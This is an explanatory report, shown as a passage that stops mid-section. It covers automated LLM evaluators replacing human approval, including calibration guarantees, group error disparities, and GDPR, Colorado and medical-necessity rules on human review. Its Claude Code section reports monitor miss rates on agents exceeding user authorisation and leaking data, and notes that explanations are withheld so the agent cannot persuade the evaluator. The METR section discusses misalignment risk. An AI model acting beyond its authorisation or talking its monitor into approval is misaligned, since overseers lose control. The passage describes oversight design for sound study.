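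The guarantee is that when the evaluator gives a verdict, it matches the human one with a probability of at least a chosen level, such as 85 per cent. The threshold achieves this with a chosen probability, such as 90 per cent, because an unlucky set of human-labelled cases can produce a threshold that is too low.

The researchers tested the method on 1,000 random splits of a set of chatbot comparisons, using 500 human-labelled cases each time to set the thresholds. The method reached its target of 85 per cent agreement with people in 91 per cent of the splits, and it gave verdicts on 63 per cent of the comparisons. GPT-4 agreed with people about 78 per cent of the time when it had to judge every comparison. When the researchers chose a threshold for GPT-4 that met the target on the labelled cases, but without the safety margin, it reached the target in only 54 per cent of the splits.

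The guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same population as the labelled ones. When the researchers tested the method on replies from different chatbots, it still reached its targets more than 90 per cent of the time, but this does not extend the guarantee to every change in the population. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* raises the concern that the method also relies on disagreement becoming rarer as confidence rises, which may not hold in practice.

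A benefits office would need an agreement target much higher than 85 per cent, because approving every claim would already achieve 98 per cent. To guarantee 99 per cent agreement with 90 per cent probability, the office would need at least 230 human-decided claims above the threshold with no disagreements, or 388 with one.

### Why an average guarantee does not protect a small group

Even a guarantee of 99 per cent applies only to the average across the cases that the evaluator answers. Suppose it answers 6,000 claims and gets 60 wrong, or 1 per cent. If 300 of the claims come from self-employed people and 45 of the errors are in that group, the error rate is 15 per cent for self-employed people and about 0.3 per cent for everyone else. The guarantee still holds, but it is of little use to an individual claimant, because her claim may be one of the 60.

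Raising the threshold may not help such a group. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues used five image and text datasets to test models that abstain when unsure (*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, 2020). As the models abstained more, average accuracy rose on all five datasets, but the group with the lowest accuracy usually gained less than the others. On a task about hair colour in photographs, that group's accuracy fell.

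This happens when a model is confident for the wrong reason. One task was to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It may then confidently label untreated patients as healthy, although they are the ones who most need a diagnosis. An evaluator could make a similar mistake if it learned that tidy payslips usually mean a correct recommendation, because many self-employed people have no payslips.

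Jones and colleagues found that abstaining improved accuracy for every group when they trained the models to be about equally accurate across groups. That training requires knowing which group each case belongs to. An office that buys its evaluator can instead set and test a separate threshold for each group, but it then needs a separate set of human-decided claims for each one. If self-employed people make up 3 per cent of claimants, a random sample of 500 claims will include about 15 of theirs, far short of the 230 needed for the 99 per cent guarantee. The office would have to deliberately sample more of their claims, and it could do this only for groups it had thought to check.

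## Can automated review replace a required human approval?

If the law requires a person to take part in a decision or review it, an automated evaluator cannot replace that person. It can sort cases, gather evidence and hold back doubtful outputs, but its approval does not count as human approval. Many approvals, however, are required only by an organisation's own policy, which the organisation can change.

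### Why a second machine does not help

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions based solely on automated processing, including those based on two automated processes. In the first example of the benefits office, an evaluator flagged 630 of 10,000 recommendations and passed 9,370 (all figures for the office are illustrative). If caseworkers read only the flagged ones and the payment system carries out the rest, the office makes 9,370 solely automated decisions a month. A panel of three evaluators would change that number, but nobody would have looked at the decisions it passed.

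A much better evaluator would prevent many claimants from being wrongly refused, but it still could not be held accountable for a refusal or hold the power that a statute gives to an official. People who think human review costs too much for what it adds can argue for changing the law, and the UK has already relaxed its rules.

Using the evaluator may also create additional legal duties. If it checks recommendations about who is eligible for benefits, it may itself count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. In Colorado, showing the caseworker a second score could increase what the office has to explain.

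### Colorado's presumption

Colorado's governor signed the Automated Decision-Making Technology (ADMT) Act, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. According to the legal blog Byte Back (2026), it replaces a broader 2024 law and applies to consequential decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. These include decisions about jobs, loans, housing, insurance and public benefits.

In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) contrasts Colorado's Act with California's privacy rules, which do not apply if a person is genuinely involved in the decision. Colorado's Act also covers systems that only guide or assist a decision, as long as they "materially influence" it, meaning that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. The Act applies to organizations of any size, including nonprofits.

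Colorado's rules put the burden of proof on the employer, because an employer could easily claim that a recruiter saw a score and ignored it, and a rejected candidate could hardly prove otherwise. The attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November 2026, and *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes the adopted text. Under Rule 6.2, an output is "presumed to Materially Influence" a decision if it ranks, scores, classifies or makes a recommendation about a person, and the deployer reviews it before or during the decision-making process.

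The deployer can rebut this with evidence that the person who decided carried out "an independent review or analysis of substantial information, other than the ADMT output". It can also show that she had the reasonably necessary time, the authority and the expertise to conduct her own review. A decision that went against the output also counts as evidence.

Rule 6.3 gives the example of a hiring manager who reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at their AI scores. The rule still presumes that the scores influenced her, because she saw them while deciding. Her employer can probably rebut this if it has evidence of her review. If she hires the first name on a ranked list, the employer has no evidence to rebut the presumption. The presumption settles only whether the Act's duties apply, not whether anyone discriminated.

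Suppose the benefits office came under the Act and its caseworkers saw an evaluator's score next to each recommendation. The state would presume that both outputs influenced them. The score would be poor evidence of independent review, since the rule calls for substantial information apart from the system's output. A record that the caseworker opened the payslips and the tenancy agreement would be much better evidence. The office could also show caseworkers the scores only after they decide. The quoted wording of Rule 6.2 would then seem not to apply, unless a caseworker reopened a claim because of its score.

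The Act's coverage of tools that only sort cases is less clear. According to the law firm Proskauer, the Act excludes tools that only prepare material for a person to review, for example by summarising it, translating it or routing it to the right desk. Seyfarth, another law firm, does not extend this exclusion to a tool that summarises or presents information but also generates a score, ranking or prediction that influences the outcome. According to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, the August draft of the rules also presumed influence when an output screened the data that the decision-maker saw and matched the final outcome.

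SIFMA (2026), which represents the securities industry, asked Colorado to recognise that sorting cases for human review does not materially influence a decision. This argument is persuasive for cases that reach a person who then starts afresh, but less so for cases that stay in the automatic queue, because the sorting means that no person will review them. An evaluator that marks a claim "probably wrong" also classifies the claim as well as routing it.

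### The review that a rejected person can request

When a covered system influences an adverse outcome, such as a refused loan or a terminated benefit, the deployer must explain the system's role within 30 days. The person can then request a human review, which the deployer must provide to the extent commercially reasonable. Under the adopted rules, the deployer has 10 days to confirm the request and 45 days to complete the review. Staney quotes the rule that AI "may not assist" in the review.

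The benefits office therefore could not send a contested refusal to an evaluator panel and have a caseworker confirm the panel's verdict. In the August draft, the ban applied to ADMT, which the Act defines. If the adopted ban has the same scope, it would cover software that suggests an answer, but software that only translates the claimant's letter or puts her documents in order may still be allowed, because the Act does not count such tools as ADMT.

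The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* sets requirements for reviewers in Rule 7.7, which became Rule 8.7 in October. Whenever feasible, the reviewer must be someone who did not make the original decision and does not report to the person who did. The reviewer must know the subject well enough to recognise when further evidence would help, and the more serious the consequences, the more they must know. Senior managers may not steer the reviewer's decision, and the deployer must protect the reviewer from retaliation.

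The August draft also required the deployer to keep a record of the reviewer's identity and training, the times of the review, the evidence available to her and her written justification. The reply to the claimant had to give reasons specific to that evidence, not just a general account of how the system works. Where possible, the deployer had to delay the adverse outcome until the review was over. This could matter more than any other part of the rule to a claimant about to lose a benefit, who might otherwise go 45 days without rent money.

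The reviewer's task depends on what may have gone wrong. In one of the draft's examples, a property company declines to renew a tenant's lease because software predicts that she will not pay. The software counted rental violations but had no record that an investigation had cleared her of them. Checking the software would not help, so the reviewer must consider the tenant's own evidence. In a second example, the tenant's record is clean and the software has all the right data, so the reviewer has reason to audit the software. If the company cannot fix it, the reviewer must examine the tenant's evidence from scratch.

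In a third example, the reviewer has much less to do. A shopper applies for a store credit card at the till, and software rejects her. The reviewer only has to confirm that the software worked and that her credit score was below the cut-off. No one has to consider whether the cut-off made sense for her. A deployer with a bad rule could pass such a review every time, as long as its software was reliable.

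The August draft also let a deployer correct a faulty system and run the decision again as part of the review. The system could then produce the new result, even though it is not allowed to assist the reviewer. The two provisions are compatible if a person diagnoses the fault and takes responsibility for the new result, but the draft does not explain this.

A deployer that wants to refuse a review as commercially unreasonable must support that claim with specific evidence. The draft lists seven factors, including the size of the harm, whether it is reversible, the deployer's capacity and the cost of the review. If the outcome severely and irreversibly denies a basic human need, the draft presumes that a review is reasonable. The deployer can rebut that presumption by showing that the review is technically or financially impossible or could not change the result.

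If 250 refused claimants a month ask the benefits office for a review and each review takes 25 minutes, the reviews take up roughly 70 per cent of one caseworker's month. The office would struggle to call this workload unreasonable when the claimants need the money to live. A shop that rejects thousands of card applications a day might have a better case.

### Objections to the rules

In the October draft, the presumption applied only if the output was consistent with the outcome. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, argued for the US Chamber of Commerce that this confused correlation with causation. A trained reviewer who independently reached the same conclusion as the tool would still trigger the presumption. The earlier example supports this objection. Careful caseworkers changed only 2 per cent of the recommendations,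 so 98 per cent of their decisions would match the system's output even though they had checked every file.

The adopted wording that Staney quotes does not make agreement a condition of the presumption, but it includes disagreement among the evidence that can rebut it. This seems to broaden the presumption, because seeing the score is now enough to trigger it. An employer could now also be tempted to have managers overrule the tool occasionally just to build a record.

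Crenshaw also objected that the rule on human review was more prescriptive than the statute, which requires only a trained reviewer with the authority to override the decision. But the reports about Cigna's doctors suggest that training and authority are not enough. Requiring time stamps and written reasons would at least leave evidence of perfunctory reviews.

The complaint about timing is harder to answer. AFSA (2026), which represents consumer lenders, warned that businesses might have only two months between the final rules and the start date to find and train reviewers, give them access to the evidence and set up record-keeping. The Chamber asked for at least twelve months. The attorney general's office had promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw pointed out that the promise does not bind later enforcement. Technology and banking groups also raised possible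 conflicts with existing laws at the hearing on 26 October, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

Consumer groups thought the draft was too weak. EPIC, a privacy organisation, submitted comments with the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay about provisions that deployers could use to evade responsibility. EPIC's counsel, Kara Williams, testified that many of the draft rules would let deployers continue to do so. The store card example gives some support to this concern, and so does the commercial reasonableness test, because the deployer is the first to judge whether a review is worth its cost.

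A court order bars the state from enforcing the Act until two weeks after the judge rules, even if the Act has taken effect by then, on 1 January 2027. Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that the AI company xAI sued in April 2026 over the 2024 law that the Act replaces. Staney says the adopted rules were not yet final in early December. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, a deployer has 60 days to cure a violation, and individuals get no new right to sue. While the order lasts, a claimant who never got her review could therefore do little about it under this Act.

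### Content moderation and medical necessity

Colorado's Act covers many kinds of decision. Some narrower laws reserve a single step for people and leave the rest to software.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, an online platform may remove a post or suspend an account without human involvement. The user then has at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge, as does someone who reported a post that the platform left up. Article 20 requires the platform to decide these complaints under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, and "not solely on the basis of automated means". Small platforms are generally exempt.

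Article 20 therefore rules out having a second model decide the complaint alone, even if that model is better than the first. But staff can supervise without reading every complaint. Software could presumably sort complaints, identify the relevant rule and propose an answer, provided that qualified staff take a real part in the decision. Colorado is stricter at this stage because it doesn't allow AI assistance in the review.

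Several US states also reserve for clinicians the decision to deny medical care as unnecessary. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another competent health professional must make that determination after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. Texas's SB 815, passed in 2025, bars insurers' reviewers from using an automated system to make an adverse determination, wholly or partly, but lets them use one for administrative support and fraud detection. Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in mid-2026, requires a medical director to review each denial individually and exercise independent medical judgement. Colorado has a separate law on AI in health insurance coverage, HB 26-1139, which also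 takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to National Law Review.

Arizona requires individual review, which rules out the kind of batch denials that former Cigna employees described. A doctor also could not consider everything on California's list in a second or two. But neither law sets a minimum review time, so an investigator would need records of what the doctor opened.

These laws are aimed mainly at refusals. Insurers can usually let software approve routine requests at once and send only doubtful ones to a clinician. California's law is slightly unclear on approvals, because the sentence reserving determinations of medical necessity for clinicians is not limited to denials. State insurance laws generally do not cover the health plans that many large US employers fund themselves, which come under federal law.

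### When the organisation made the rule

A company that requires human approval only as a matter of policy can replace it with an automated evaluator whenever it chooses. Meta planned to do this for up to 90 per cent of its product risk reviews, which look for harms such as those to privacy or young users before a change goes live. NPR reported the plan in May 2025, based on internal documents, in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks*. Until then, human reviewers had largely decided whether updates to Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp could go ahead. Under the plan, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an instant decision that listed the risks and the requirements to meet before launch. The team could still ask for a human review, but would not get one by default.

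Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and would keep human experts for novel and complex issues. The documents, however, showed that it was considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Much depends on who decides that a change is low-risk, and under the new process, the team that wants to launch the product supplies the answers. Zvika Krieger, Meta's former director of responsible innovation, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that their employer does not evaluate them mainly on privacy.

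In October 2025, Business Insider reported that Meta had told some employees in its risk organisation that technology was replacing their roles. Michel Protti, who leads privacy for Meta's products, wrote to staff that the automated process gave more accurate and reliable results. The reporting gives no catch rate for the old reviews or the new ones, so outsiders cannot check his claim. An internal review rule may also rest on a legal requirement. Meta has less freedom than most companies to change its reviews, because its 2019 settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission requires a privacy review of new and modified products.

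Anthropic has published error figures for a much smaller kind of approval. Its coding agent, Claude Code, normally asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. Users approved 93 per cent of these requests, and Anthropic was concerned that they had stopped paying attention. *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes a setting in which an automated evaluator decides instead. A quick check stops any action that might be a problem, and a slower check then reasons about those actions. The evaluator receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action.

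On 10,000 actions from real use, the first check alone wrongly stopped 8.5 per cent, and the two checks together wrongly stopped 0.4 per cent. Together they missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9 and 30 per cent. On 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, the evaluator missed 5.7 per cent. If the evaluator stops an agent three times in a row, or 20 times in a session, the user has to step in.

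Whether this is better than asking the user depends on how carefully the user reviews requests. A catch rate of about 83 per cent would improve on someone who clicks "approve" without reading, but the 93 per cent approval rate does not prove that most users do this, because most requests are probably harmless. Anthropic itself does not recommend auto mode as a replacement for careful human review where the stakes are high. The legal requirements also depend on the agent's task. Letting it rename a file without asking is a matter of policy, but if it can stop a claimant's payment, the laws on automated decisions apply to the office.

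The frameworks that leading developers have published leave decisions to release new AI models to people. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses automated tests to check whether a model may have reached a dangerous level of capability, and experts investigate further where necessary. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, decides whether to release the model and accepts any remaining risk. A board committee can review the decision. Under the 2025 versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision.

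These companies wrote their own frameworks and can rewrite them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes this a little harder. It requires a large developer to publish its framework and follow it, and to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change. The law does not require a person to approve each release, so a developer could in principle hand that decision to an automated evaluator if it published and justified the change.

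People who approve a release also depend on evidence their own company produced, so an outside check can help. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, published one in October 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by pursuing goals their developers did not intend. METR tentatively agreed, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, and it gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. It found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

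METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because it had seen examples that do not appear in the public version. But an outside reviewer can still reach the wrong conclusion if the company leaves something out of what it shares. And because METR's opinion does not bind Anthropic, it can inform whoever signs off on a release but cannot replace their approval.

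### Which tasks can move to an evaluator

| Rule | What an evaluator can do | What a person must do |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, where no exception applies | Sort cases, gather evidence, hold decisions back | Take a real part in each decision before it takes effect |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Monitor the system and raise alerts | Oversee it, with the ability to override or stop it |
| Colorado, original decision | Any task, including the decision, with the required notices | Nothing, but a proven independent review can take the decision outside the Act |
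| Colorado, requested review | Log the request and track the deadlines | Review the decision without AI assistance |
| Digital Services Act complaints | Sort complaints and propose answers | Supervise the decision and take a real part in it |
| State laws on medical necessity | Collect records, check forms, usually approve | Decide each denial |
| Internal policy | Whatever the policy allows | Whatever the policy reserves for people |

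Sorting cases is the easiest task to hand over to an automated evaluator, provided that a person still reviews every case where the law requires it. At the benefits office, an evaluator could put the most doubtful refusals at the front of the queue, so that caseworkers read them in the morning, when caseworkers are most alert. But if the office stops reading the rest of the queue, the evaluator's ranking determines which claimants get a human review.

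An automated evaluator can also safely gather evidence under most of these rules, but its selection can influence the decision. If it extracts three payslips and leaves out a letter about a dismissal, the caseworker may reach the wrong result even after a conscientious review. She needs access to the whole file, and the office should check from time to time whether she opens it. In a review requested under Colorado's Act, it would be better for her to gather the evidence herself.

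An evaluator can block an output without approving anything. Blocking a refusal is usually harmless if the claimant keeps her money in the meantime. But blocking a grant leaves her without money while she waits, as happened to Uber's suspended drivers. California's law on medical necessity treats delay by software the same as denial. The office would need a short time limit after which a held grant goes to a caseworker.

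Auditing can be almost entirely automatic, because it comes after the decision and no law accepts it as a substitute for the review. An automated evaluator could search the records for refusals that a caseworker approved within seconds, or for identical written reasons across hundreds of files. In Colorado, the office should run the evaluator only after the reviewer has finished, since an evaluator that checks her draft and suggests changes would be assisting her.

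## How do people keep the final decision in a review with several stages?

People keep the final decision only if they control which cases reach them and nothing takes effect without going through them. An office can lose this control unintentionally when a manager sets a threshold, a timer releases a case that nobody opened, or a caseworker picks from a shortlist. Software then decides most of the outcomes, including those of any cases it filters out before a person sees them.

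### How authority moves to the software

A score threshold determines how many people get a human review. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics. Eight versions of the setup, with different instructions or output formats, matched human coders on 68 to 70 per cent of questions. Yorke then applied the same rule to all eight versions, sending any output that scored below 0.99 to a person. The share sent ranged from 0.9 to 41.0 per cent, depending on the version. At the benefits office, that range would mean 90 to 4,100 claims a month (all figures for the office are illustrative).

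The lowest figure came from the version where the model reasoned before answering. Its confidence scores were close to 1 for almost every output, including those that differed from the human labels. The software may have read the score before the model reached its final answer, so the result does not show that reasoning makes models overconfident. An office could make the same mistake without noticing, because its policy would still require a person to review uncertain outputs.

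People can also lose the final decision through the default, meaning what happens when nobody acts. If recommendations take effect after 48 hours unless a supervisor objects, they all take effect while she is on holiday. People can lose the decision even when a case waits for their review. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that if an AI agent keeps working while a case is pending, a rejection may come after other steps have already relied on the rejected work. For example, the office's software might cancel a claimant's linked housing payment before a caseworker opens the disputed refusal.

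A shortlist has a similar effect. In *When AI Screens People Out, It Is Making a Decision*, Strydom (2026) criticises an assistant that law firms use to screen enquiries. Its vendor claimed that the assistant only applied the firm's criteria and did not decide whether anyone had a case. Strydom imagines a New Zealand caller who lost her job 80 days ago and has 90 days from then to raise a grievance. The assistant marks her "not a fit", no lawyer sees the enquiry, and ten days later it is usually too late to raise one. Because lawyers see only the enquiries the assistant accepts, they can correct its mistaken acceptances but not its mistaken rejections.

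*AllotNet* (2026) describes a system for allocating humanitarian aid that may put applicants in a queue for human review but may not reject anyone on its own. This rule protects applicants from automatic refusal, although someone at the bottom of a long queue may wait so long that the protection makes little difference.

### Limits on handing over a statutory power

Limits on how UK public bodies can transfer decisions are much older than data protection law. If a statute gives a decision to a particular person, that person generally may not hand it to someone else. The main exception is the *Carltona* doctrine, named after a 1943 case, which lets authorised officials decide on behalf of their minister. Lord Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, warned in his lecture *AI and Public Law* (2025) that nobody can assume that either this exception or a statutory power to delegate to another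 person covers software.

A public body should therefore ask first whether it has the legal power to decide this way. Lord Sales sees less of a problem where an official actively decides with the help of AI. The power is more doubtful where people supervise the system but take no part in individual cases, as with the recommendations that the benefits office's panel approves and no caseworker reads.

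A second rule forbids "fettering" a discretion, which means applying a policy so rigidly that individual circumstances no longer count. An authority may follow a policy in most cases, but it must be willing to listen to someone with a reason for an exception. This matters more for a discretionary hardship payment than for a benefit based on fixed income limits. A caseworker who refuses every hardship claim with a low score would probably break the rule, because the score cannot reflect a fact that the software never considered.

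Officials can take advice as long as they make the decision themselves. In *Lavender* (1970), a housing minister refused permission to dig gravel on farmland because his policy was to refuse whenever the agriculture minister objected. Although he had signed the refusal, the court held that he had in effect let the agriculture minister decide. An official who always follows a machine's recommendation is in much the same position.

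Lord Sales thinks that automated tools could be lawful if the official can show that she exercised meaningful oversight, had the authority and competence to change the result, and considered all the relevant data. He suggests using AI to raise red flags for "more detailed consideration" by a person, which implies that the unflagged cases should get some consideration too. He also thinks it helps that software can apply a policy consistently, since courts increasingly value consistency. His lecture is not a ruling, and the law may change. Local Government Lawyer reports that the Law Commission, which recommends reforms to Parliament, has chosen automated decisions by public bodies as one of its next projects.

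### The Tameside duty to inquire

An official who does decide must also inform herself properly. This rule comes from *Secretary of State for Education and Science v. Tameside MBC* (1976), a judgment of the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court. Tameside council had planned to abolish its grammar schools, which select pupils by ability, but a new council elected in May 1976 decided to keep them. The education secretary ordered the new council to carry out the old plan. He could do this only if he was satisfied that the council was acting unreasonably. He doubted that the council could choose pupils for 240 grammar school places before September, partly because teachers had threatened not to cooperate.

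The judges ruled against the minister. As Huq (2026) explains in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, Lord Diplock asked whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could manage a reasonable selection without the teachers. Lord Wilberforce added that if a judgement depends on facts, a court must check that those facts exist, even where the statute only requires the minister to be "satisfied".

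A caseworker who signs a refusal that an AI system recommended and three evaluators approved needs the facts of the claim, because the evaluators' approval does not establish whether the claimant meets the conditions for the benefit. Huq argues that if the AI materially influences the decision, the duty of reasonable inquiry also covers whether the system is suitable and reliable. How much inquiry is needed depends on the statute and on how heavily the official relies on the system. The duty applies even when a person takes a real part in the decision, so it can help claimants who fall outside the UK's safeguards for solely automated decisions.

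Lord Sales lists what courts should check that the official considered:

- whether the system's inputs are relevant to the purpose of the decision
- how accurate the system is in live use
- how much weight to give factors that the system leaves out
- how uncertain the causal link is between the inputs and the prediction.

A caseworker could hardly investigate all this for each claim, but her office could do it once, keep the results up to date and give them to her. If she knew that the panel missed nearly a quarter of wrong recommendations, she would find it hard to justify signing a refusal just because the panel had approved it. Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision making* similarly warns councils that they may struggle to defend a decision if they cannot explain where its key inputs came from or how good they were. Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on the use of AI tools in the asylum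 process* (2026) found that nobody had adequately assessed how two such tools affected the quality of decisions.

The duty is not very strict, however. In a 2014 case about the reburial of Richard III, the court held that the choice of what inquiries to make is mainly up to the authority. A court steps in only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. The legal scholar Paul Craig questions whether this is enough for AI and suggests closer scrutiny where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq thinks the existing test is adequate, because information about a system becomes central once an official relies substantially on that system. Kumar-Banerjee (2026), in *The Tameside Duty Under the Adults At Risk Policy*, discusses a recent case that suggests a stricter duty for some decisions to detain migrants.

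Claimants may also struggle to prove a breach. Courts reviewing official decisions do not normally hear witnesses or order the authority to disclose documents, and Lord Sales expects that claimants will have to gather inaccessible technical details in a short time.

### What the panel sends to people

The benefits office's three correlated evaluators disagreed on 770 of the 10,000 recommendations and all rejected another 328. If the office sends both groups to caseworkers, they will review 1,098 recommendations, including 154 of the 200 that are wrong. The other 46 wrong recommendations will take effect without human review because all three evaluators approved them.

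If caseworkers catch 70 per cent of the errors that reach them, they find about 108 of the 154 and miss 46. Including the errors that never reached them, about 92 remain. If they read all 10,000 claims and caught errors at the same rate, 60 would remain.

A compromise is to have people read every recommended refusal and any grants that the panel flags. The third row of the table assumes 2,500 refusals a month, with errors and flags spread evenly between grants and refusals.

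| What people read | Claims read | Errors that reach a person | Errors left | Hours, at 25 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 10,000 | 200 | 60 | 4,170 |
| Claims the panel flags | 1,098 | 154 | 92 | 460 |
| Flagged claims and all refusals | 3,324 | 165 | 84 | 1,380 |

Reading all refusals triples the work and only reduces mistaken refusals from about 23 to 15, but these mistakes leave people without money.

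To match full review, caseworkers who see only the flagged claims would have to catch 140 of the 154 errors in them, or about 91 per cent. They might do better than 70 per cent, because 14 per cent of the flagged claims are wrong, compared with 2 per cent of all claims, and rare errors are easier to overlook. Ten caseworkers would also have over 80 minutes for each claim, but they would lose that extra time if the office cut its staff in line with the number of claims. Even perfect caseworkers would miss the 46 errors in claims they never saw, so this pipeline could not match a full review that caught more than 77 per cent of errors.

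The comparison changes if caseworkers also overturn 1 per cent of the correct recommendations they read. Full review then leaves 158 wrong decisions, as in the earlier example, and the pipeline leaves roughly 100. The two methods leave the same number of wrong decisions when caseworkers overturn about 0.4 per cent of correct recommendations, which is roughly the rate for the careful caseworkers in an earlier example. But caseworkers may overturn more of the recommendations on flagged claims, because the flag suggests that something is wrong.

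The pipeline would still be unlawful where a person must take part in every decision, because 8,902 claims would go through with no person involved.

### Rules for each stage

Under the strictest rule, an evaluator may block an output but never release it, so an evaluator's mistake can delay a claim but cannot finalise it. People must still read every output. An office that cannot do this could let evaluators release grants but not refusals, as in the third row of the table.

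Reviewers should record their own decision before they see the evaluators' verdicts, which would otherwise anchor them. The caseworker could then read the objections and change her decision, and the software would save both answers. This takes longer than checking a specific objection, such as a misread payslip. It also works poorly if only flagged claims reach her, because she then knows that at least one evaluator objected. The office can prevent this by mixing in some claims that the evaluators approved, without marking which ones they are.

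A person should review a case when evaluators disagree or when they all object. Agreement between evaluators is a weak reason to skip review. All eight of Yorke's setups gave the same label to 908 questions, but on 191 of these the label differed from the human one. The human coders may have been wrong about some of the 191. However, all eight setups used the same model, so they were likely to repeat its mistakes.

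People also disagree with the system and with each other. *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, summarises an EDPS checklist on human intervention. High-stakes decisions may need a second reviewer, a senior manager or some way to break a tie. DLA Piper also warns that a reviewer may have to justify disagreeing with the system more fully than agreeing with it. The office could ask for two sentences of justification either way, although this adds time to every claim, even the easy ones.

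Silence should never count as approval. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes a design in which the action pauses until the reviewer decides, and the software then records her decision and continues accordingly. Waiting for each decision can create a backlog. If 55 claims a day reach caseworkers who can handle 50, the backlog grows by 100 claims in a month of 20 working days. The office can pass overdue claims to another caseworker and keep paying existing claimants in the meantime, but it will not recover all the overpayments. Sending reviewers fewer requests also helps, since review gets worse when requests become too frequent, according to the same paper.

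Offices can plant known errors at the start of the pipeline to test the evaluators and the caseworkers together. Of 100 planted errors that resemble the real ones, caseworkers should receive about 77 and correct 54. If they receive only 40, the panel or its threshold needs checking. If they receive 77 but correct only 30, the problem lies with the human review. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends including known-wrong cases in reviewers' training as well. Planted errors take work to write and remove, and they test only for mistakes that somebody has already thought of.

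People should also control thresholds, instructions and model updates. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes that recalibrating a monitor can change which cases reach people, even if the reviewers' screen looks the same. The benefits office could require a named manager to approve each change after seeing how many claims the updated system would send to caseworkers and how many known errors it would miss. Requiring approval delays improvements as well as mistakes, and a supplier that updates its model every few weeks may not want to wait.

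Finally, reviewers need a way to stop the system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* gives the example of a recruitment tool that transcribes what applicants say and makes more errors for some than for others. The people assessing individual applicants can ignore the tool's evaluation and judge for themselves. The two groups that oversee the whole system and its legal compliance can switch the evaluation off. A benefits office could likewise let any caseworker pause one type of claim and let supervisors stop the whole system. About 500 claims arrive each working day, so a false alarm would delay many of them, and the office needs a plan for processing the urgent ones by hand.

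### What a 5 per cent audit reveals

People can find the errors that the panel lets through only by auditing the claims it approved. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends checking flagged cases to estimate false alarms and a sample of unflagged cases to estimate misses. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) applied this approach to automated tests of an AI application. Two people judged 20 cases that had failed the tests and 40 that had passed, without seeing the automated verdicts.

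At the benefits office, a random 5 per cent audit covers about 445 of the 8,902 approved claims and takes about 185 hours a month. On average, the sample will contain two or three of the 46 errors. Even if the auditors recognise every error in the sample, there is a one in ten chance that they find none. If they recognise only 70 per cent, that chance rises to about one in five.

People can therefore learn little about the panel from one month's audit. If the auditors find two errors, all the approved claims could plausibly contain from 5 to about 140. A year's audits would contain about 28 errors and narrow the range to between 31 and 67 a month, if nothing changed during the year.

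The audit would also be slow to show that the panel had got worse. Suppose the number of errors the panel misses doubles from 46 to 92, and the office investigates whenever an audit finds at least five. The office would notice the change in only about half the months, and would have a false alarm roughly once a year. Planted errors would reveal the decline sooner if it affected the kinds of error the office plants.

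Strydom recommends weighting such audits towards rejections, where a mistake does the most harm and nobody else will see it. The office could audit a larger share of rejections and adjust its overall estimate to account for the uneven sampling. If it audits decisions before they take effect, it can correct the errors it finds before they harm the claimant. The other 8,457 approved claims still get no human review.

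### Measuring the system before and after review

Good review can hide a decline in the system it corrects. In the paper *Minimal Oversight* (June 2026), Azevedo calls this masking. In its main example, an AI system is right 66.7 per cent of the time and a reviewer corrects 70 per cent of its errors. After review, 90 per cent of the results are correct, so the system looks 1.35 times as accurate as it is. A manager who sees only the final results may give it more autonomy than it should have.

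Suppose the AI system's errors at the benefits office double from 200 to 400 a month, while caseworkers read everything and catch 70 per cent of the errors. Accuracy before review falls from 98 to 96 per cent, but accuracy after review falls only from 99.4 to 98.8 per cent. If the office then reduced human review because the final results still looked good, most of the extra errors would reach claimants. Azevedo recommends recording results before and after review separately, and using the results from before review to decide how much to trust the system.

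The paper also gives a formula for how much review is necessary:

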